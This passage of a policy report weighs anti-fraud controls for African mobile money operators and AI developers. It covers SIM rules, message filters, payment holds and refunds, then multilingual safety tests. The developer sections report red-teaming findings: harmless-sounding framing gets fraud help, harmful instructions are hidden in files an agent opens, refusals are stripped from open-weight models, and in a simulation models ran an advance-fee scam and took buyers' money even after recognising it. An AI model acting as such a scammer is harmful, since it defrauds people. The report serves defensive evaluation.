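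Neither rule affects cards already registered in somebody else's name. In The Citizen's *TCRA steps up fight against mobile fraud in Morogoro*, a district commissioner warns people who register SIM cards for customers against illegally holding more than 1,000 registered cards. Philippine police found one person with 600 cards, which was possible because the country's registration law sets no limit, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Scam call incidents jumped 78% in 3rd quarter of 2025*.

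ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, found no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime. Mozambique's regulator has since credited a new registration process with a 64% fall in telecom fraud in 2025, to 195,045 cases. Telecompaper's *Mozambican telecom fraud drops 64% in 2025* reports losses of 128.3 billion meticais, about $2 billion, from those cases. That would be around a tenth of the country's economic output, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong. The cases also include schemes that cheat phone companies rather than their customers.

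This control works just as well when scammers tell more convincing lies. But it harms people without identity documents, and anyone whose details a dishonest seller has used to register extra SIM cards. If the regulator blocks that person's identity number, it punishes them for the seller's fraud.

### What Tanzania's 19% fall counts

Tanzanian newspapers have reported two separate 19% falls in mobile fraud. IPP Media's *TCRA cancels 12,896 fraudulent SIM cards* reported the first, at the end of 2024, and Daily News' *Mobile money scam attempts decline as ‘Sitapeliki’ campaign bears fruit* reported the second, in mid-2025. The Citizen's *Kilombero tops mobile money fraud cases as incidents surge* reported a 33% rise between the two. The numbers fit together as one quarterly series, which The Citizen's *Government, telecoms join forces to combat growing mobile fraud* extends into 2026.

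| Quarter | Count | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 16,002 | |
| October–December 2024 | 12,896 | −19% |
| January–March 2025 | 17,152 | +33% |
| April–June 2025 | 13,837 | −19% |
| July–September 2025 | 12,475 | −10% |
| January–March 2026 | 9,817 | |
| April–June 2026 | 7,334 | −25% |

The earlier estimate of 160,000 recorded attempts a year was calculated as if the 2025 totals were monthly. As quarterly totals, they come to about 55,000 a year, or one recorded attempt for every about 330 Tanzanians who encountered a scam attempt.

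These figures probably count SIM cards and phone lines rather than fraud attempts. IPP Media describes the 2024 figures as cancelled SIM cards, and The Citizen describes the 7,334 in mid-2026 as phone lines that investigators had linked to fraud. allAfrica's *Tanzania's Digital Rise* (2026) calls the same 7,334 "fraudulent attempts". One line can send thousands of messages, so the number of lines could fall while the number of messages rises. The count also depends on how hard investigators look.

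Stricter enforcement of SIM registration is a doubtful explanation for the first fall. The count was apparently already falling when ministers ordered tighter registration, according to Daily News' *Online fraud down by 28pc as measures intensified*. In the quarter of the 19% fall, the count dropped by 75% on the Yas network and 9% on Vodacom, but rose by 52% on Airtel, 12% on TTCL and 6% on Halotel, so Yas must account for more than half of the net fall. A national rule should have affected every network, and its effect shouldn't have vanished the next quarter. For the second fall, Daily News credits public awareness, regulators and the operators' own security together.

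The longer trend is more encouraging, as the count fell 54% in under two years. Repeating IPA's 2025 survey would show whether users also encounter scams less often.

### Sender rules and spam warnings

Operators can make impersonation harder by contacting customers from only one number. Daily News reports that in Tanzania this number is 100. A customer who knows the rule can reject a fake customer care call without judging what the caller says. The rule barely inconveniences honest users, but it doesn't help against a scammer who poses as a relative, or one who has saved their own number in a shop's phone under the operator's name.

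Text messages can also show a sender's name instead of a number. A network can reserve names such as "M-PESA" for their owners and reject messages from anyone else who uses them. Scammers can still text from an ordinary SIM card and fool people who don't check the sender.

Networks can label suspicious calls and messages too. In India, AI systems flagged 22.99 billion of 721.79 billion incoming calls (about one in 31) and 1.44 billion of 836.31 billion text messages (about one in 580) between April and June 2026, according to the telecom regulator TRAI (2026). Airtel Africa reported flagging 205 million texts in six months across 13 countries, according to Tech Economy's *Telecom operators must step up as fraud threats surge*. These counts of warnings don't show how many were correct or whether any prevented someone from losing money, and much spam is only unwanted advertising.

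Airtel Tanzania credits its spam alert with reducing fraud on its network. In the same period, fraud cases rose by 67% on Halotel and 34% on Vodacom, according to IPP Media's *Airtel Tanzania turns the tide on fraud after AI spam alert launch*. The alert may have worked, but scammers may have switched to SIM cards from Airtel's rivals. Airtel had also had the most fraud cases for two quarters, so its numbers might have fallen without the alert.

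Scammers can also switch from texts to calls. In the Philippines, recorded scam texts fell by 42% in the third quarter of 2025, to 37,609, while scam calls rose by 78%. PhilSTAR Life quotes a speaker who attributes the fall in texts to people learning to distrust links. Neither distrust of links nor a text filter helps against scam calls.

### Message filters in Malawi and Ghana

Message filters learn from messages that people have labelled as scam or genuine. The Malawian and Ghanaian studies gave more weight to words that appear in few messages, then trained simple statistical models to separate the two groups. Neither used a language model as its main method.

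Taylor and Robert trained models on 80% of a set of 676 messages, half of them scams, and tested them on the rest. Their best model on the Chichewa originals was 98% accurate, with three mistakes in about 136 messages. But they had made many of the scam messages by rewording 126 real ones. If versions of the same scam ended up in both the training and test sets, the model was tested on some messages very similar to ones it had trained on.

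The researchers also tested whether a filter could work on English translations, which would let developers use tools made for English. The best model was 99% accurate with human translation and 97% with Google Translate, a difference of two or three mistakes. After the researchers added 148 genuine messages from phone companies, one type of model was 96% accurate on the Chichewa originals and 92% on machine translations, where it missed 13% of scams instead of 6%. Translation errors can therefore make a filter less accurate, but these tests are too small to measure the loss precisely.

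In Ghana, Salifu and Nantogmah trained and tested filters on 220 messages. They replaced amounts, phone numbers and menu codes with standard labels so that the filters wouldn't memorise particular ones. Their best model averaged 96.6% accuracy in repeated tests on parts of the training data, then classified all 44 messages in the final test correctly. It takes up 0.18 megabytes and processes each message in less than a thousandth of a second, so even a cheap phone could run it.

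The final test contained only 16 genuine messages. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. A test would need about 3,000 genuine messages and no false alarms to show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

Neither study tested the filter on scams written by AI. The Ghanaian filter relied heavily on demands to send money and requests for a PIN, and an AI model can word the same request in many ways. Salifu and Nantogmah call their work a proof of concept and list deliberate rewording as something to test. They cite an earlier study in which simple filters became much less reliable when researchers altered the text to evade them.

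A network operator can check information that these text-only filters don't use, such as whether the sender's SIM card is an hour old and has already texted 800 strangers. Scammers can't change this information by rewriting the message.

### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a scam, and a filter catches 95% of scams but flags 1% of genuine messages. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are scams and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 warnings, or about 9%, are right.

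A customer who gets ten messages a day would see a false warning about every ten days and a correct one about every three and a half months. Many people would learn to ignore the warnings. If the filter deleted messages instead of labelling them, it would remove about ten genuine messages for every scam, perhaps including payment confirmations.

If scams were this rare, only about one in 20 warnings from the best Chichewa model would be right, because it wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine messages. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would make about half of the warnings right. AI-written scams might make a filter miss more, but false alarms are the more urgent problem for these filters, because improving detection from 95% to 100% would barely raise the share of correct warnings.

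Where the filter runs also matters. About 35% of the phones connected in Tanzania in June 2026 were smartphones, based on the regulator's figures in allAfrica. A filter app won't work on the rest, but the network can add a warning to the messages they receive.

### Names, warnings and delays at payment

M-PESA shows the recipient's registered name before payment. This check would expose a scammer who claims to be the welder but uses a stranger's account, unless the victim believes an excuse such as "that's my wife's number". Scammers could make such excuses more convincing by using a model to answer the victim's doubts. Showing names also helps scammers, because anyone can start a payment to see who owns a number and then cancel it. Operators can reduce this misuse by showing only part of the name and limiting how many payments a person can start and cancel.

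A warning is more useful if it contains a fact the customer doesn't know. Customers soon ignore "Beware of fraud", but "This account is two days old" gives them a reason to stop. A scammer who is still on the phone can explain away either message, so both work less well against a more convincing scammer.

A delay gives the victim time to think or call somebody. CGAP counts it among "positive frictions", which are deliberate pauses and checks. The burden on users depends on how many honest payments the delay holds up. Mobile money accounts worldwide average about 210 transactions a year. If 14 in 100 users lose money once a year, as in IPA's Kenyan survey, there is about one theft per 1,500 transactions.

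Suppose an operator delays the riskiest 1% of payments by an hour, and these include half of all thefts. If half of these victims realise in time that they are being scammed, the operator delays 58 honest payments for each theft it prevents. For a theft of $19, the Kenyan median, the delays are worthwhile if each costs an honest payer less than about 33 cents. The cost may be that low when someone is paying next month's rent, but not when a hospital won't treat a patient until it is paid.

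Limits on the first payment to a new recipient would mainly reduce the largest losses. They would also obstruct legitimate large payments such as school fees, so customers need a way to raise the limit beforehand. If customers could request a higher limit while making the payment, a scammer could coach them through the request.

### Checking for SIM swaps and scam calls

A mobile network records exactly when a number moves to a new SIM card. The operator can block large payments and PIN resets for a day or two after the swap, and a bank can get the swap date from the operator before it sends a one-time code. The check doesn't depend on what the fraudster says. But an operator could undo the benefit by lifting the block for anyone who passes a voice identity check, because a cloned voice might pass too.

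Most people who replace a SIM card are honest. Safaricom's figures show 40 malicious swaps in every 750,000, so a restriction on all new SIM cards would affect about 18,750 customers for each malicious swap. If it prevented a theft as large as the Sh597,100 (about $4,600) taken from the Kenyan police officer, it would save about 25 cents per restricted customer. This can justify a low spending limit for a day, but probably not a complete freeze on somebody whose phone has just been stolen. Customers could remove the limit by showing identification in a shop, though rural customers may live far from one.

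British banks use GSMA's Scam Signal, which gives them information from the phone network about a customer's calls around the time of a payment. This can suggest that a scammer is talking the customer through the payment. A mobile money operator that also runs the phone network already has both the call and payment data, so it could pause a payment to a new recipient when the customer has just spoken to an unknown number.

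This would work whether the scammer uses a script, a chatbot or a cloned voice, but only if the call goes over the phone network rather than WhatsApp. People also have honest reasons to pay someone they have just spoken to, so the call should count as one warning sign among several. To limit the loss of privacy, the network could tell the bank only whether the payment looks risky and keep the call records to itself.

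### Safaricom's 94%

In October 2026, Safaricom's chief executive said the company uses AI to prevent 94% of attempted fraud in real time (Whitehead, 2026, *Safaricom Says AI Blocks 94% of Fraud*). The statement doesn't define "attempted fraud", which could mean a scam message, a suspicious login or a payment to a scammer. The 94% could be a share of attempts or of money.

If Safaricom's 94% block rate refers to payments to scammers, it is hard to reconcile with what users report. In IPA's 2025 survey, 14 of every 100 Kenyan users had lost money within a year. If those losses were the 6% of attempted payments that got through, 100 users would have tried to pay scammers about 233 times, an average of more than twice each. Some of the losses involved fake apps or other companies, and Safaricom's system may have improved since, but that is unlikely to explain such a high number.

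The company also needs to know how much fraud it missed. Njaaga reports in *Banks lose Sh1.9bn to fraud as mobile money scams rise* that Kenya's recorded mobile money fraud losses were Sh1.09 billion, about $8.4 million, in 11 months of 2026. IPA's survey implies losses of about $257 million over 11 months. If the 94% is a share of money and counts only the recorded losses as missed fraud, the system would have stopped about $131 million. If losses were at the survey's level, that $131 million would be only about a third of the money scammers tried to take.

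We don't know whether Safaricom calculated it this way. It could clear this up by publishing the number of attempts of each type, how it finds the attempts it missed, and how many legitimate payments it blocks.

### Stopping the money after payment

Stolen mobile money can be gone within an hour, so the operator has to freeze it quickly, and a hotline with a long queue is of little use. Tanzania has a free code, 15040, for reporting scams. Operators could go further by adding a menu option, available even on basic phones, that lets a victim dispute their last payment and immediately holds that amount.

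Complaints to regulators arrive too slowly to guide the choice of controls, and they are very rare. The Communications Authority of Kenya's *Report of Consumer Complaints* (2026) lists 16 complaints about fraudulent calls and messages from January to March, all from customers who had first complained to their provider. By comparison, IPA's survey implies about a million victims in any three-month period.

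Automatic refunds would make reversal fraud by dishonest buyers easier, so holding the disputed amount while somebody investigates is safer. A hold still hurts an honest seller who needs the money, so operators should hold only the disputed amount and give the recipient a quick way to appeal.

Operators can look for money mules without waiting for a complaint. Software can flag a new account that receives money from many strangers and empties within minutes, or a handset that has used 20 different SIM cards. The operator can then delay withdrawals until the account owner shows identification.

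The software checks how an account is used, so a more convincing lie doesn't help a scammer avoid detection. Scammers can respond by spreading payments over more accounts, but they must then recruit and pay more money mules. If operators stop enough of the takings, even a scam that uses AI becomes unprofitable. False alarms remain a problem, because someone who collects contributions for a funeral also receives many small payments and withdraws them quickly. If an operator blocks such people without a prompt human review, they may return to using cash.

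### Who bears the loss

The main question for a refund rule is whether it covers payments that the customer approved. The Reserve Bank of India's 2017 circular on customer liability, extended to non-bank wallets in 2019, covers unauthorised transactions. A customer who carelessly gives away a code bears the loss until they report it, and the provider bears any loss after that. In February 2026, the Reserve Bank proposed compensation of up to 25,000 rupees for small frauds, so the 2017 circular may no longer fully determine who bears the loss.

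The Philippines' Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act of 2024 requires institutions to repay losses if they lacked adequate fraud controls. It also lets them hold disputed money for up to 30 days and makes acting as a money mule a crime. Britain has gone further for bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money. The sender's and recipient's banks split the cost, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for money mules.

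Regulators often revise refund rules. Before budgeting for refunds in Nigeria, Kenya or Ghana, an operator needs to check whether the current rules cover a payment made with the correct PIN, and who has to prove that the customer was careless.

More convincing AI scams would strengthen the case for refunds. A rule that blames customers for revealing a code is fair only if a careful person would have spotted the lie, and that becomes less likely as the lies improve. Refunding every loss in IPA's Kenyan survey would cost about $9 per user a year, or 76 cents a month if operators passed it on in fees. False claims would raise that cost and better controls would lower it. Operators might also close the accounts of customers they consider risky, so a refund rule needs to limit when they can do that.

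### Teaching customers

Tanzania's Sitapeliki campaign encourages people to identify and report scams. Another campaign, "Futa! Delete! Kabisa", tells people to delete fraudulent messages instead of forwarding them. If people delete messages without reporting them, the authorities lose evidence and can't conclude from a drop in reported fraud that the campaign worked.

In earlier experiments, training hardly helped listeners spot cloned voices, and many university staff clicked on phishing emails despite regular training. None of these studies measured whether training reduced mobile money customers' losses.

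Operators and regulators could test whether a campaign reduces the share of users who lose money to scams by starting it in randomly chosen districts several months before the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 6% to 4.5%, researchers would need to interview about 3,500 people in each group. They would need more if people in the same district have similar experiences.

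CGAP recommends teaching simple, repeatable actions instead of raising general awareness. Telling customers to look for spelling mistakes was never very reliable, and it prepares them poorly for AI-written scams. It is better to teach them to check their balance from the phone's menu before "returning" money, and to call a relative back on a number they already have. Both habits work even when the customer believes the lie. They take a minute, though the relative may not answer.

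### Which controls to pay for first

The judgements below combine the limited evidence with how each control works.

| Control | Does a better lie weaken it? | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on SIM registration | No | Excludes people without documents |
| One official number for operators' calls | Little, if customers check it | Almost none |
| Text-only message filters | Probably | False alarms and missed messages |
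| Recipient's name and warnings | Yes | Some loss of privacy; repeated interruptions |
| Delays on risky payments | Partly, because the victim must realise in time | Late payments in emergencies |
| Limits after a SIM swap | No, unless a caller can get them lifted | A day or more of restricted spending |
| Checks on recent phone calls | Little | Use of private call data |
| Holds on suspicious receiving accounts | No | Delayed wages, sales or contributions |
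| Refunds | No | Higher fees; possible account closures |

An operator with a small budget should probably start with temporary limits after SIM swaps and with detection of money mules. It already has the data for both, and both work on basic phones. A single official number is cheap enough to add immediately. Message filters can wait until a test on several thousand genuine messages shows that most of their warnings would be right.

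Regulators have to protect people from the controls as well as the scams. They could require operators to report how many honest customers they block, how long each hold lasts and how many appeals succeed. But fraud drives people away too. In a Peruvian survey that CGAP describes, 11% of users affected by fraud or other problems with digital finance stopped using it. A control that locks out a few people for a day may still keep more people using mobile money than it drives away, but an operator has to count both groups to find out.

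## Choosing controls for model developers

Companies that build AI models can train them to refuse to help with fraud, filter what users send and receive, and ban scammers' accounts. These controls only affect people who use the company's products, and some work less well outside English. In a 2026 test by government AI safety institutes, the stronger of two models refused 56% of fraud requests in English but only 39% in Swahili. Monitoring accounts is probably more useful than refusing single requests, because a scammer's messages often look harmless one at a time.

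### Why fraud is hard to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples and rewarding it for declining them. This works best when the request itself reveals the harm. But a landlord's rent reminder and a scammer's demand for money can use the same words, and the model has no way to check whether any rent is due.

When Mai tested 14 models on fraud, 88.5% of their answers were refusals or too generic to use. The models helped more when a request sounded harmless than when it stated a criminal purpose. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) tested 40 coding models by asking them to copy a real website and giving an innocent reason. None refused outright, although at least 16 failed to produce a page that loaded.

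Counting refusals can also give the wrong idea of how safe a model is. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Each model held 120 conversations in English, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations.

Grok 4.7 refused every time, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations. Counting only refusals and warnings understates the difference in safety between GPT and Opus, because buyers paid in 90 of GPT's conversations and 25 of Opus's. Fewer of Opus's buyers paid because it usually agreed to wait for payment until delivery. These rates don't predict how often real people would pay, since Squire designed the simulated buyers to be persuadable.

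Even when the models recognised the scam, in their reasoning or their messages, they still took the money in 133 of 472 conversations. Squire found that they tended to consider whether they themselves were being honest, rather than what the buyer could lose. A developer could train models to consider the buyer's risk, which a model can do without being certain of the seller's intentions.

### The joint test in nine languages

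*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two unnamed models as AI agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated 156 English tasks about fraud or leaks of private information into eight languages, and built simulated tools so that the AI agents couldn't harm anyone.

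Kenya handled the Kiswahili testing and wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which covered phishing and impersonation. Its tasks referred to Safaricom and M-PESA, so the test has some direct connection to mobile money.

Human reviewers read the AI agent's reasoning, actions and final answer. When the user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only if it refused outright. The table gives these pass rates for fraud in the four languages with comparable results.

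| Language | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56% | 44% |
| Japanese | 53% | 33% |
| Kiswahili | 39% | 19% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 38% | 28% |

Neither model reliably refused harmful fraud requests, even in English. In Kiswahili, the larger model refused 25 of 64 and the smaller one refused 12. Each model did each task only once, so chance could explain part of the gap between languages, especially for the larger model.

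English wasn't safer on every kind of task. The smaller model passed 35% of the fraud and privacy tasks in French and 24% in English. A model passes by refusing harmful requests or completing harmless ones, so a low score can reflect poor ability as well as unsafe behavior.

Two other models judged the results, and they were much less reliable in Kiswahili than in French. On fraud tasks, they disagreed with the human reviewers 30% and 38% of the time in Kiswahili, compared with 10% and 14% in French. They were usually more lenient than the reviewers. In one task, they classified a request for the AI agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A developer who relied on such a judge could easily miss a 17-point gap between English and Kiswahili.

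### Refusing or failing to understand

A model that answers a harmful Twi request with nonsense hasn't helped a scammer, but it hasn't refused either. In the August 2026 study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, Oppong and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking inside small open-weight models. As a model reads a request, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for harmful and for harmless English requests, and the difference between the averages gave them a "refusal direction". They then measured how much of it appeared in each African language:

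retained share = (English difference · other language's difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference) × 100

The dots mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A language that produced exactly the English difference would score 100%, and one with an unrelated difference would score zero. Swahili in a Llama model scored 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or 27%. In the main results, every other combination of model and language scored below 10%, and several scores were negative.

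The models' answers suggest two kinds of failure. A Mistral model gave a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, so it understood the request but didn't refuse. In Twi, another model copied the question or produced Bible verses instead of answering. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that garbled text and the way models split up words, particularly in Amharic, could have distorted their measurements. They also tested only models with 7–8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the best current ones.

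Researchers don't agree on where the failure occurs. Oppong and colleagues think models mostly fail to connect harmful requests in these languages with what they learned to refuse in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models represent the harm but don't act on it. If that is right, developers may be able to improve refusals without first teaching the model much more of the language.

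In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers scored whether six older models understood each harmful request and whether their answers were harmful. The models' refusal rates were as high as 69% in English and as low as zero in Yoruba. Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which made them look safer than they were. One model trained on 101 languages understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

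Suppose a model understands 30 of 100 harmful requests and helps with 12. It appears 88% safe, but it helps with 40% of the requests it understands. If the next version understands all 100 and helps at the same rate, it will help with 40. The Canadian team in the joint test expected something similar for Farsi, where the AI agents often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it.

Some current models do much better. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful and harmless requests set in African countries and had native speakers check them in ten languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Twi and Amharic. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored models' answers out of 100.

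| Model | Safe handling, African languages | Safe handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in scores between English and African languages is only about two points for GPT-5.6 Luna but 44 for the old Llama model. The judge may favour the top scorer, which comes from the same company. The scores average ten languages and many kinds of harm, so they don't show how Luna handles fraud in Twi. The results also contrast with an earlier test in which GPT-5.2 refused nothing in Swahili, so developers shouldn't assume that the problem has gone away.

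### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. The developer can update it without retraining the main model. But a filter trained mainly on English may do badly in other languages.

Azime and colleagues tested specialised filters using F1, a score that falls when a filter misses harmful text or flags harmless text. Nearly half scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, and guessing would score around 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful text, while most of the others flagged too much harmless text. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter filter on their own data, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A developer may therefore not need a large filter for a language with a few thousand good examples.

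In the joint test, a small filter flagged every Farsi fraud prompt, but the Canadian team doesn't report how often it flagged harmless Farsi messages. Some of the fraud tasks began with an innocent request and hid the harmful instruction in a file that the AI agent opened later. If the filter checked only the opening request, its perfect score could mean that it flags too many harmless messages.

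A filter that blocks every message resembling a scam would also block people who paste in a message to ask whether it is a scam. A developer therefore has to test the filter on these questions as well as on scammers' requests.

### Monitoring accounts and checking identity

A message asking a parent for school fees could come from a school or a scammer. An account that writes the same request under 40 different names is more suspicious. Developers can use software to look for such patterns across conversations, then have a human reviewer decide whether to ban the account. OpenAI and Anthropic have already removed scam networks this way.

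How quickly a company bans a scammer's account matters as much as whether it does. In the earlier cost example, 1,000 messages brought 50 replies and two payments. At that rate, about 20 people have already paid if the company bans the account after the chatbot has handled 500 conversations, compared with about one if it acts after 25. Fraud that takes minutes leaves less time for review than a romance scam that takes weeks.

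Legitimate businesses also send many similar messages. A lender in Accra may use a chatbot to remind thousands of customers about payments, and a mistaken ban could stop its customer service. The model developer should be able to limit how quickly an account can generate messages while someone reviews it. Reviewers need to read the language the messages are written in, because someone who relies on software to translate Twi may miss the difference between a reminder and a threat.

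A banned scammer can open another account. An identity check makes this harder, but asking only for a phone number won't stop someone with a supply of registered SIM cards. Requiring an identity document is stronger, though fraudsters already use stolen documents, and many honest people don't have any.

Developers could reserve the stricter identity check, such as asking for a passport, for customers who want to automate thousands of conversations. Someone asking a chatbot to correct a letter shouldn't have to go through it. A scammer who handles ten chats by hand would avoid the check, but would also give up most of the time that AI could save.

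### Sharing signals with operators

An AI company may see a scammer's conversation, while the mobile money operator sees only the payment. If they share information, the operator can hold the money and the AI company can find the account used to write the message.

A chatbot might write replies that tell dozens of people to send money to the same mobile money number. If a reviewer confirms that this looks like fraud, the AI company could send the mobile money operator the number and the time, without the rest of the chat. The operator could check whether strangers are paying into that account and delay withdrawals. The operator could also send samples of reported scams to the AI company, which could search for the chatbot accounts that generated them.

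A company that finds the text of a scam message in a chat has to check whether its model generated the message or the user pasted it in. Victims paste in the same words when they ask a chatbot about a suspicious message, so matching the text alone would lead the company to report them too.

The shared data could also expose innocent users to the police or to a hostile government. Companies should limit it to the payment details needed to investigate a suspected fraud, delete it after a fixed period, and never let the operator close an account based on this data alone. A useful pilot would count how many thefts the operator stopped and how many honest users it delayed.

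### Consent and watermarks for voice tools

A voice-cloning company can ask the user to tick a box saying that the speaker agreed. It can also require the speaker to read aloud a sentence the company has just chosen, then compare that reading with the uploaded recording. The live reading is better evidence of consent because a scammer who has only found a clip of somebody's son online can't easily supply it. The company would need an exception for people who want to recreate a voice they lost through illness.

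Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of the six companies did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the researchers could easily clone voices from public recordings with those four products, which had no technical check that the speaker had consented. Most of the companies also did little to establish who their customers were.

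More recent evidence is limited. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which is not a regulator, filed a complaint alleging that one of the six, Speechify, still relied on little more than a checkbox.

In letters from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED how they verify consent and how many users they had caught cloning voices without permission. ElevenLabs said it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses software and people to find violations, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). The other three hadn't replied to Axios when it published its story.

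A list of celebrities whose voices a company won't clone won't help a mother who gets a scam call in her son's cloned voice. The list may also leave out the people impersonated in fake videos from mobile money markets, such as a Safaricom executive or a Ugandan businessman. Voice-cloning companies could let mobile money operators and banks in these countries add their executives and spokespeople to the list.

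A watermark is a signal in the audio that software can detect but people normally can't hear. It could show that a recording came from a particular company's tool. But the person answering a phone call can't check for it, and the phone line might damage it. Watermarks should be more useful against faked investment and overdraft videos, because Facebook could scan each upload before anyone sees it.

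Consent checks and watermarks don't affect a scammer who uses a downloadable tool without them. A voice with no watermark may therefore still be fake, and an operator shouldn't treat the missing watermark as proof of identity.

### The limit that open-weight models set

Once a developer releases a model's files, it can't ban people from using existing copies or add filters to them. Others can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Mai found that 22.5% of answers from models altered this way contained material ready to use in a crime, compared with 5.6% across all models tested.

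The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If controls on closed models stopped every scammer who needed a new ability, and an open-weight model offered the same ability six months later, the controls would mainly have delayed those scammers by six months. The delay could still be worthwhile if operators used it to improve their checks on receiving accounts.

In Squire's test, buyers paid in 76% of conversations with the six open-weight models and 40% of those with the four closed models. But one of the closed models, GPT, got buyers to pay in 75% of its conversations, so a scammer writing in English might not have needed an open-weight model to run this scam.

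Cost isn't much of a barrier either. For four of the open-weight models, the seller's side cost less than half a cent per payment. At roughly that price per conversation, answering the 50 people in the earlier example would cost about 25 cents, compared with $12.50 for human labour. Real victims might need longer conversations, but even ten times the price would be $2.50.

Language may be a larger obstacle. Gemma 4 31B scored 46.8 for language quality across AfriGuard's ten African languages, compared with 86.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A 9-billion-parameter open-weight model adapted to African languages did no better, scoring 46.3. Controls on closed models therefore probably matter most for outsiders who want to write a language such as Twi, because the alternatives that run on modest equipment are poor. They matter less in Swahili, which most models handle better, and hardly at all for a local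 scammer.

The scores don't cover the largest open-weight models, which may write these languages much better. But few scammers own the hardware to run a very large model, so many would have to rent access from a hosting company. That company can monitor accounts and ban users even though it didn't develop the model. Controls on hosting companies would leave scammers with fewer easy alternatives after closed-model developers ban them.

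### Chatbots that check for scams

The same chatbots can help people avoid fraud. The best available figure is OpenAI's estimate that people use its models to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. The estimate covers all languages, so it doesn't show how often people check M-PESA messages in Swahili. It also doesn't measure whether the answers they get are right.

A chatbot's accuracy matters because a wrong answer can make people trust a scam more. Suppose 500 people ask a chatbot about scam messages, and 50 of them would have paid if they hadn't asked. Everyone it warns refuses to pay, but 30% of those it wrongly reassures go on to pay. If the chatbot catches 90% of the scams, 15 people pay. If it catches half, 75 pay, which is more than the 50 who would have paid without it. In this example, the chatbot has to catch more than two-thirds of the scams to reduce the number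 of people who pay.

*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models missed many phone scams, invented facts, or changed their verdict after small edits to a message. It also notes gaps in testing across languages. Current models may do much better, but a high score on English emails wouldn't show that they can judge a short text in Chichewa.

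Some messages don't contain enough information for anyone to tell whether they are genuine. A forged payment confirmation can match a real one word for word. The chatbot can still protect people by always recommending the habits that operators should teach: checking the balance and calling the relative back.

Many mobile money users have basic phones and can't easily open a chatbot. An operator could offer a free number where customers forward suspicious texts and get a reply in the language they normally use. The operator could then add information the chatbot lacks, such as whether the payment mentioned in the text took place.

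### What to measure in each language

Before release, developers should test their models for fraud separately from other harms and publish the results for each language, because an average across 40 languages could look good even if the model failed badly in Luganda.

| Measure before release | What a refusal rate alone would miss |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests understood, and share of those answered | Nonsense that looks like a refusal |
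| Whether the simulated victim loses money in a full conversation | Models that refuse rarely but protect the victim in other ways |
| Share of ordinary reminders and customer notices blocked | Businesses that can't use the model for normal work |
| Scams missed and genuine messages flagged when users ask for advice | False reassurance and needless alarm |
| How local the model's messages sound compared with free translation software | How much an outsider would gain |

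With 64 harmful fraud requests per language, the joint test can estimate a refusal rate only to within about 12 percentage points. About 400 requests would narrow this to five points. AfriGuard has roughly 500 harmful requests in each of its ten languages, though only some concern fraud. For Somali, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures refusal gaps in open-weight models, and native speakers have verified a Somali safety test. Developers would still need to commission new fraud tests for languages such as Luganda and Chichewa, and keep some of them private so that models can't learn the answers.

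Native speakers should score at least a sample of every test. If an automated judge's scores differ from theirs on 30% of the Kiswahili answers, the developer shouldn't use the judge alone to decide whether a model is ready.

After a model's release, the most useful numbers are how many conversations a scam account completes before the developer bans it, how often banned users return, and how many appeals succeed. Reporting these by language would show whether scammers working in Swahili, for example, go undetected for much longer than those working in English. Mobile money operators could help by reporting scams they trace to a model, including those the developer's monitoring missed.

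Developers should repeat the refusal tests whenever a model gets much better at a language. A model that used to answer harmful Luganda requests with nonsense may now answer them well.
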